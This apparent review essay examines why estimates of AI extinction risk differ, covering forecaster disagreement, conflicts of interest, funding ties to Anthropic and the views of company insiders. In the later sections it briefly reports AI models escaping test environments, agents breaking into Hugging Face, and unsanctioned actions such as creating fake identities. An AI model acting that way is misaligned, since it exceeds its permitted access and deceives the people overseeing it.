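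The sceptics were rarely persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they expected to become more worried if somebody demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system, so the 5 per cent figure doesn't mean that nothing could change their minds. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a demonstration.

Apart from this, the two groups mostly needed different evidence to change their minds. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group's views were about misalignment and research on preventing it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Answers to questions on popular topics, such as the economic effects of AI in the next few years, would do little to change either group's views.

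The tournament had run into the same problem, because people with very different views on extinction risk often made similar short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the questions whose answers were known and found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Slow change or a new species

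Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 per cent, and the concerned group's was 88 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

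Their estimates of harm over the next thousand years were similar too. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in that period at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon such harm might come.

A survey after the 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. Among those who answered, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225 per cent. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the experts gave a median of 6 per cent and the superforecasters 1 per cent. When the deadline for extinction was also extended to 2200, the medians were 7 and 3 per cent, a ratio of a little more than two. The gap in percentage points grew, though, from about 1.8 on the first question to 4 on the last.

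Some sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places, but that accounts for only part of the difference. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

The sceptics started their estimates from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

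The two sides disagreed less about what should be done. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and others found their own estimates worryingly high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Newcomers move more than experts

People who have not heard the arguments before change their views more easily. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

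| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose by one band, to 60–80 per cent, but this overstates the change, because 61 per cent of people stayed in the same band and the mean rose by only about 6 points, to 56.9. Two people accounted for the fall among experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing.

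The event had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Newcomers to the subject had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were already about as worried as the rest of the audience before it began. An hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

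AI experts are not always familiar with the arguments either. In Field's survey, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better. For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58 per cent knew at most the name. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

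Most of Field's respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed with one of its central claims, that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than other respondents about some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

In Field's experiment, a dramatic account of the near future had about as little effect as an ordinary news story. If experts were sceptical mainly because the danger was unfamiliar, reading about it should have made them less so. But only 87 people got past the reading, roughly 22 for each of the four passages, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. At least one respondent rejected the argument for a reason, complaining that the passage naively extended a line on a graph. Views also shifted only slightly in AI Impacts' informal polls of the public.

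### Why so few people moved

Different starting assumptions can keep people's estimates apart even if they agree about every argument they hear. Suppose a new argument doubles everyone's odds. A concerned person at 25 per cent moves to 40, and a sceptic at 0.1 per cent moves to 0.2. Both have reasoned correctly and given the argument the same weight, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

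The economist Robert Aumann proved that disagreement can't last under ideal conditions. As Bostrom and colleagues summarise the result, rational people must hold the same estimate if they start from the same probabilities and all know each other's current estimates and that everyone is rational. But people rarely start from the same probabilities, and the two groups in the institute's project clearly didn't.

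This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't explain where the starting assumptions came from. A person may trust long chains of reasoning because of temperament, which would be selection, or because they have spent ten years among colleagues who reward it, which would be influence. Eight weeks of debate would be unlikely to undo either.

Group loyalty may have added to the stalemate. One tournament participant thought that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. In the later project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign of important new information. That is sensible, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first,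 a group's views can stay the same for a long time. Six of the 11 concerned participants did lower their estimates, though, mostly for reasons unrelated to their opponents' arguments, so they weren't simply defending a position.

Poor incentives could also explain much of the persistent disagreement. The tournament rewarded people for persuading others and for predicting what others would say, neither of which requires being open to persuasion. Forecasts for 2100 also carry little risk of embarrassment. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked more for evidence confirming their views when they were less likely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other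 participants were.

That pattern also has an innocent explanation, because anyone who thinks the danger will come from much more powerful systems should give low estimates for the next few years and high ones for later. The overestimates are harder to explain away. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. He arrived unprepared to argue the point.

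Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts overall. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew their friends' opinions.

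The choice of participants probably made convergence less likely. The 11 sceptics had already been through months of argument in the tournament and had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent. The concerned participants had been recommended for their ability to present the case for concern. Anyone who would easily change their mind after a few weeks of argument had probably done so earlier or never qualified. This is the same filter that Trammell described, applied to both groups. Many of the tournament's experts had also encountered the case for AI risk long before it started, since 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

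Disagreements persist in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, few of whom had abandoned their original theory. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

A better test of one-sided exposure would start with people who have no settled view. Researchers could give a random half of them several weeks of the best arguments for expecting catastrophe, give the other half the best arguments against, and then swap. Both halves would finish with similar estimates if the order made no lasting difference. If their estimates still differed because of which side they heard first, a newcomer's first reading group or first employer would matter more than anything they read later.

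## Does a stake in an organisation change what people believe about risk?

People who join an organisation hear arguments for a particular view of risk, and they also gain reasons to want that view to be true. A safety researcher who decided that AI was harmless would need another career, and a founder who decided that it would probably kill everyone would have to justify running the company. Both have a conflict of interest, which is a personal stake that could sway their judgement, even if it doesn't. Experiments show that stakes bias what people sincerely believe as well as what they say in public. It is harder to tell whether they raise or lower estimates of AI risk, because most people in the field have several stakes that favour different answers.

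### What people stand to gain or lose

Equity is usually the largest financial stake for company staff. Carlsmith, who planned to accept equity when he joined Anthropic, thought a shareholder might judge a model to be safer than it is without noticing the bias. A shareholder might also see the danger clearly and still choose what is best for shareholders, though this would not change their risk estimate. Carlsmith thought the conflict was worst for leaders, who have the most equity and influence, but staff without equity may also hesitate to risk their salaries by annoying people. He had thought about using the money for donations, his own security and helping his family.

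A shareholder can have a selfish reason to risk extinction for money, although people sometimes object that nobody would, since shareholders would die too. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares that would become worthless if the company stopped work for safety reasons, and values their own life at $10 million. If they were purely selfish, they should want the company to stop only if that cut their chance of dying by more than 50 percentage points. They could believe that stopping would reduce the risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent and still prefer to carry on. Most people also care about others, which gives them more reason to want the company to stop.

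Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One person admitted answering that they would not be happy. The question may help the company find people who care less about money, but it also favours candidates who can guess the answer the company wants.

Friendships can matter as much as pay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

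The next table shows which way each stake would probably push the risk estimates of five kinds of people, with "up" meaning a higher estimate. These are predictions based on people's incentives, and nobody has measured most of the effects.

| Stake | Safety nonprofit's researcher | AI company's safety researcher | AI company's founder | Grant-maker | Professional sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
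| Salary | Up | Unclear: the team needs a danger, the company needs customers | Down | Up, if the job is to fund AI safety | Down, if employers or audiences pay for scepticism |
| Equity | Usually none | Down | Down, most strongly | Down, if the fund owns AI shares | Down, if they invest in AI |
| Grants | Up, or towards the funder's view | Usually none | Usually none | Up, since a bigger risk justifies a bigger budget | Towards the funder's view |
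| Prestige | Up | Unclear | Unclear: the technology should look powerful but safe | Up, if they backed the field early | Down |
| Friendships | Up | Unclear: friends in both camps | Down | Up | Down |
| Sense that one's work matters | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Towards the middle | Down |

People who want their work to matter have a reason to avoid very high estimates of risk as well as very low ones. Suppose a research programme would halve the odds of catastrophe. It would cut a risk of 2 per cent by about 1 percentage point, a risk of 50 per cent by about 17 points, and a risk of 98 per cent by about 2 points. Someone who has spent ten years on the programme would therefore find it most comforting to believe that the danger is serious but still avoidable.

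An AI company benefits when customers and investors think its technology is powerful, and a warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. But the same warning may scare customers away or bring unwelcome regulation. The company's safety researchers gain most if people think that the danger is real but that their employer can manage it.

A stake in an organisation can badly distort someone's belief about how much its leading the field would reduce risk, without changing their overall risk estimate. Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if their employer leads and 30 per cent if a rival does, and thinks each is equally likely to lead. Their overall estimate is 25 per cent. If self-interest changed the first two figures to 10 and 40, the overall estimate would still be 25 per cent, but the apparent benefit of the employer leading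 would triple. A survey that recorded only overall estimates would not detect the change.

### Experiments that gave people a side

People's beliefs may have led them to their stakes, so psychologists and economists have tested the effect of stakes by assigning them at random.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a Texas lawsuit, one representing an injured motorcyclist and the other the driver he was suing for $100,000. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for coming close. When students knew their side before reading the case file, those representing the motorcyclist predicted awards $18,555 higher on average than those representing the driver. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was $6,936. Of the pairs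 who knew their sides before reading, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

Everyone had the same incentives when they made their predictions, so most of the bias must have come from reading the file with a side in mind. If people form beliefs about AI risk the same way, those who studied the evidence before taking a job in the field should be less biased than those who read most of it afterwards.

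Babcock and Loewenstein also found bias among experienced negotiators. With Xianghong Wang, they asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list districts comparable to their own, a common starting point in pay talks. The districts the unions listed paid about 2.4 per cent more than those the boards listed. Disagreements about AI risk also depend on which comparison people start from, such as the usual slow pace of change or the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, so a stake in an organisation could easily influence which one people choose.

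Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described two experiments on auditing in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). In the first, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined working for the company that produced the accounts, and half for an outside firm. The first group was on average 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed accounting rules, although no client paid them.

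The second experiment, which Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman reported in full in 2010, tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an auditor for one of them, and estimated the company's value. The experimenters then asked the auditors to estimate privately what value impartial experts would give, and rewarded accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors. They had nothing to gain by pretending at that point, so a reporting effect can't explain the difference.

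In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and the prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The experts used two rating scales, and the difference was larger on the one that left more to their judgement. Estimates of extinction risk rely on judgement far more than either scale did.

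Arguing for a position can also make people believe it. *Self-Persuasion* (Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, 2022) surveyed competitors at international debating tournaments. The organisers assigned sides at random, and debaters had about 15 minutes to prepare. By the time they started to speak, their factual beliefs had moved towards the side they had to defend, and they had become more confident in its case. Neither hearing the other side's arguments for an hour nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed the effect. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, perhaps because debaters are used to arguing both sides, unlike company spokespeople or campaigners, who defend the same side every day.

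The bias in these experiments was moderate. If a stake raised risk estimates by 30 per cent, as it raised the auditors' valuations, the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent would become 6.5 per cent, far below the 25 per cent median at the Summit on Existential Security. But the experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved small sums, whereas a career may affect what someone reads and whom they trust for decades. The experiments show that honest people with a stake are likely to be biased, but we can't use them to estimate how large the bias is in AI safety.

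### Sponsored drug trials

The evidence from medicine covers much longer periods and much larger sums. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers to compare drug and device studies that manufacturers sponsored with studies they didn't. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked (margin of error 19 to 37 per cent) and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19 to 51 per cent). The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

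The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual checks of research quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so a reader who examined only the methods would have missed the difference. Sponsors can get a good result in other ways, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. They may also have picked more promising drugs, as with the cancer studies that Goldman cited.

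In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) cites the Cochrane review while questioning whether the groups that test AI models are independent. The review is most relevant to published tests, where a company can choose tests that its model is likely to pass and a nonprofit can search for the one set-up in which a model behaves alarmingly. It is much less relevant to risk estimates, because it compared published studies and didn't measure what the researchers believed.

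### Prestige without money

Some of the experiments suggest that bias doesn't depend on money, since the 139 auditors only imagined a client and the debaters were competing to win. Psychotherapy research provides evidence from real careers, because many researchers who compare therapies favour one, often one they trained in or helped to develop. In a 1999 review of 29 such comparisons, Lester Luborsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between which therapy the researchers favoured and which one did better. An overview of 30 meta-analyses by Thomas Munder and colleagues (2013) found a lower average correlation of 0.26.

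These correlations can't show that loyalty to a therapy biased the results, since researchers may prefer a therapy because it works. Prestige also isn't completely separate from money, because a successful therapy can bring income from training courses and books. But the pattern suggests that professional commitment deserves about as much suspicion as sponsorship. If so, that suspicion applies equally to a researcher known for warning about AI and a professor known for mocking the warnings.

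Fame may make people's estimates more extreme in either direction. Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than the others. This may be because journalists seek out bold forecasters or because attention makes forecasters bolder. An AI expert who puts the risk "somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent" will probably get fewer interviews than one who says 99 per cent or zero.

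### The charge that companies sell fear

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case that year in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, since regulation could protect their companies from new competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. All three critics had stakes of their own, since Andreessen and Sacks were technology investors, Ng ran a fund for AI start-ups, and strict rules could have cost any of them money.

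In 2026 critics extended the charge to the groups around Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) accused the company's allies of backing organisations that warn about AI. In a post on X, the commentator Bass (2026) described a loop in which Anthropic's rising shares let its early investors give more to groups that publicise the dangers of AI, and the publicity helps Anthropic obtain the regulation it wants.

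One reply to the claim that Anthropic uses fear of extinction to impress investors is that the company said much less about the danger when it was selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan notes, but companies list even remote risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

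That reply doesn't cover regulation, since a company could frighten politicians while reassuring investors. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company might do this because it sincerely feared AI or because it expected to cope with the rules better than its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as accepting outside evaluators but being willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, which also fits both explanations. If Anthropic backed a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, that would be better evidence that its fear was sincere.

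Commercial interest also can't explain where the worry about advanced AI came from. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI were warning about it long before Anthropic existed, and they had no product to protect.

### The charge that researchers need a crisis

In the same essay, Andreessen said AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and advised readers to judge their statements with that in mind. Other critics say the researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

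Defenders of the field usually reply that AI safety is a terrible way to get rich or famous. They add that most of its technical researchers could easily find other work if the danger turned out to be small, because other employers want their skills. The same accusation would fit people who study nuclear war or climate change.

This reply was strong when the field was a few poorly funded nonprofits, but it is weaker now, particularly for safety staff at AI companies. Many of Anthropic's employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A safety researcher who joined early may have made more money than almost anyone in another branch of science. Warnings can also bring fame. Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, although he gave up unvested equity by leaving.

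But money of this kind gives company researchers a reason to want their employer to succeed, not to exaggerate the danger. For researchers at nonprofits, rising company pay strengthens the reply in one respect. Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and could earn $1 million at an AI company. Staying costs $800,000 a year, so greed is a poor explanation for the choice. The choice is good evidence that the researcher is sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. Higher company pay may also leave nonprofits with a larger share of people who object to the companies on principle, which would be a selection effect.

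### The charge that equity makes staff complacent

Critics of the companies make the opposite accusation, that staff who own shares underestimate the danger or find excuses to carry on. They often cite the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signatories rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety. The crisis had put in doubt a planned deal to let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

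The OpenAI employees' letter is weak evidence that equity changed anyone's beliefs. Signing was in their financial interest, but many may have signed because they trusted Altman, thought the board had explained itself badly or felt pressure from colleagues who could see who had signed. Selection could also explain the signatures, because people who thought OpenAI was reckless would have been less likely to work there.

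Some shareholders haven't become complacent about risk. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report that political donations by OpenAI staff favoured the side Anthropic supports on AI regulation over the side their own leaders support. This suggests that owning shares in a company doesn't always lead people to share its political interests. Donors are a small and unusual group, though, so their donations don't show what most staff believe.

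Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, said that Anthropic and every other leading company should slow down, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. A slowdown could lower the value of that stake, so his statement is better evidence of his real opinion than a reassuring one would have been.

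### How company wealth reaches safety nonprofits

Moskovitz is also the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, mainly through Coefficient Giving. Part of the fortune that funds these nonprofits therefore depends on the success of Anthropic, which they criticise or test. Bass estimated that the Anthropic stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and said it belonged to the Good Ventures Foundation, which Moskovitz and Tuna set up. Their spokesman declined to tell the Times which nonprofit has the shares.

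*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives an example of what this money pays for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company asked the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much investors think the companies are worth.

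Bak-Coleman describes the same structure more broadly. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the groups that evaluate the companies, and staff move between all of them. He asks how people would react if oil company investors paid for the bodies that inspect oil companies. He expects defenders to answer that investors have given their shares away and former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks the structure would undermine public trust even if everyone behaved well.

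A nonprofit researcher's direct financial interest in Anthropic's share price is probably small. If a damning report lowered the price by 1 per cent, and a funder with half its assets in Anthropic cut every grant in proportion to its loss, a researcher who gets a $200,000 salary from one of those grants would lose $1,000 a year. An Anthropic employee with $5 million in shares would lose $50,000 at once. Displeasing the funder is a greater risk for the researcher, because a funder who dislikes a report can end the whole grant. But some funders may not object to a damning report; Moskovitz, for example, wants Anthropic to slow down.

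Bass claimed that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, and also that the same funders pay journalists to spread alarm through the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI. Money from one source could make one group too lenient and another too alarmist. If so, knowing where the money came from doesn't tell us which error to expect, and critics have to look at each group's work.

Anthropic's stock market listing could multiply the sums involved. The company sold shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. At $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's contribution at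 $53 billion. At the closing price on 23 November, the total would be about $70 billion.

Most of this money hasn't moved yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, can then keep the proceeds for years. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own Public Benefit Fund, but hasn't said when the fund will start to pay out. The founders' separate promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity isn't legally binding.

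Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because the donors also care about global health and animal welfare. If 5 per cent of the $70 billion did, that would be $3.5 billion, or nearly a hundred grants the size of Redwood's.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that the money will favour groups that test models, do technical research or write practical rules, and will pass over PauseAI and MIRI, which want development to stop. Transformer has a stake in the subject too, because Coefficient is its main funder and the Tarbell Center publishes it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

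If donors favour groups that employ less worried people, their donations could lower the field's average risk estimate without changing anyone's mind, just as rapid hiring can lower the average at a company.

METR told Transformer in March 2026 that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

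Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company.

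## Do insiders know something that outsiders cannot see?

Employees of AI companies have a stake in what they believe about AI, but they also work with models that outsiders can't use. In August 2026 Anthropic described "Model 2", an unreleased system that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could read that the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but they couldn't try it. If insiders expect more from AI than outsiders do, this kind of knowledge may be the reason.

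Insiders may also learn about dangers first. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, as Fortune reported. Some staff must have known before the public did. Outsiders with special access have seen similar behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute is a government body that doesn't depend on either company's sales, so its findings are useful confirmation that the insiders' concerns have a real basis.

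### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that both groups expected rapid progress, but staff expected much more. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that the groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

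| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (people with jobs) |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% (people with jobs) |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (people who use AI at work) |

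The Nobel question is the fairest comparison because everyone was judging the same thing. The questions about people's own work are harder to interpret. A programmer at Anthropic who answers 75 per cent and a nurse who answers 28 per cent may agree completely about what AI will be able to do, because they are answering about different jobs.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median growth rate was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public. According to Park, differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

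Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The researchers concluded that staff and the public don't seem to have different theories of the labour market, only different experience of what AI can do. The result is also weak evidence that staff weren't protecting their employer, since they might then have predicted enormous progress while denying that it would raise unemployment. But the link could be equally strong in both groups even if staff expected less unemployment than the public at every level of automation.

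The two surveys used different methods. The polling company Morning Consult questioned adults who had signed up to an online panel, then weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its staff internally and didn't weight the results. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Members of the public did, and between 12 and 21 per cent chose it, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out. Leaving them out can't explain the gap on the Nobel question. Even if 21 per cent chose "don't know" and all of them would otherwise have said yes, the public figure would rise only from 39 to 52 per cent.

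Non-response bias among staff could matter more. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the 1,334 who answered in August were probably a minority, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part.

### Why staff might expect so much

Anthropic's headline figures compare all staff with all adults at a single point in time, so they can't separate the effects of selection, influence and information. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since someone who thinks AI will soon stall has less reason to work for an AI company. Anthropic's staff are also likely to be younger and more technical than the average American. Programmers at a bank would be a better comparison group, and they might expect nearly as much progress as programmers at Anthropic.

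Anthropic's employees may also get some of their expectations about AI from their chief executive, Dario Amodei. He leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). About 1,200 of the employees surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If many of them got the idea from Amodei, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,200 separate judgements.

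Staff also have unusual experience of working with AI agents. Anthropic published a study of its own workplace, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), on the same day as the survey. It found that by August, the AI agents that staff worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Sacher and colleagues cite this study when they discuss where the staff's expectations come from. Anyone who watches agents do this much has good reason to expect them to do more, though Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI far more than most employers have.

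The workplace study doesn't show that experience caused the expectations, because new employees encounter the agents, their colleagues and Amodei's talks at about the same time. Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff would help. If people in their first week already gave answers close to veterans', selection would be the most likely explanation. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, about half the staff had joined since February.

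A difference between newcomers and veterans would be harder to interpret, because someone who joined Anthropic in 2021, when it was a small company full of safety researchers, may have differed from a 2026 recruit from the beginning. Anthropic could avoid this problem by asking the same people on their first day and again a year later. Wilmers and colleagues similarly compared the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

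Even a before-and-after survey couldn't separate the effect of information from that of social influence. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing employees who can use the strongest internal model with employees who can't but attend the same talks. If only those with access raised their expectations, information would be the better explanation, provided the company hadn't first given access to employees who already had the highest expectations.

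Anthropic also had an interest in the results. It published them a month before it sold shares to the public, and investors like to hear that the people closest to a technology expect it to transform the economy. One of the researchers, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company chose the questions and ran the staff poll itself. In response to a Redwood Research blog post about Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research, a reader suggested that outsiders could write the survey they would like companies to give their researchers.

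### Experts who work elsewhere

If knowledge of AI were enough to produce the expectations of Anthropic's staff, experts elsewhere should share them. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century.

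These dates can be consistent with the staff's answers, though they sound far more cautious, because someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 but not expect AI to outdo top professionals in every office job until 2047. The panel also answered before the events of the summer and autumn. The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', so specialist knowledge doesn't always lead people to expect faster progress.

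In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through conferences, and 5,410 American adults. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Forty-seven per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. By June 2026 the share of the public who were more excited than concerned was 9 per cent, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

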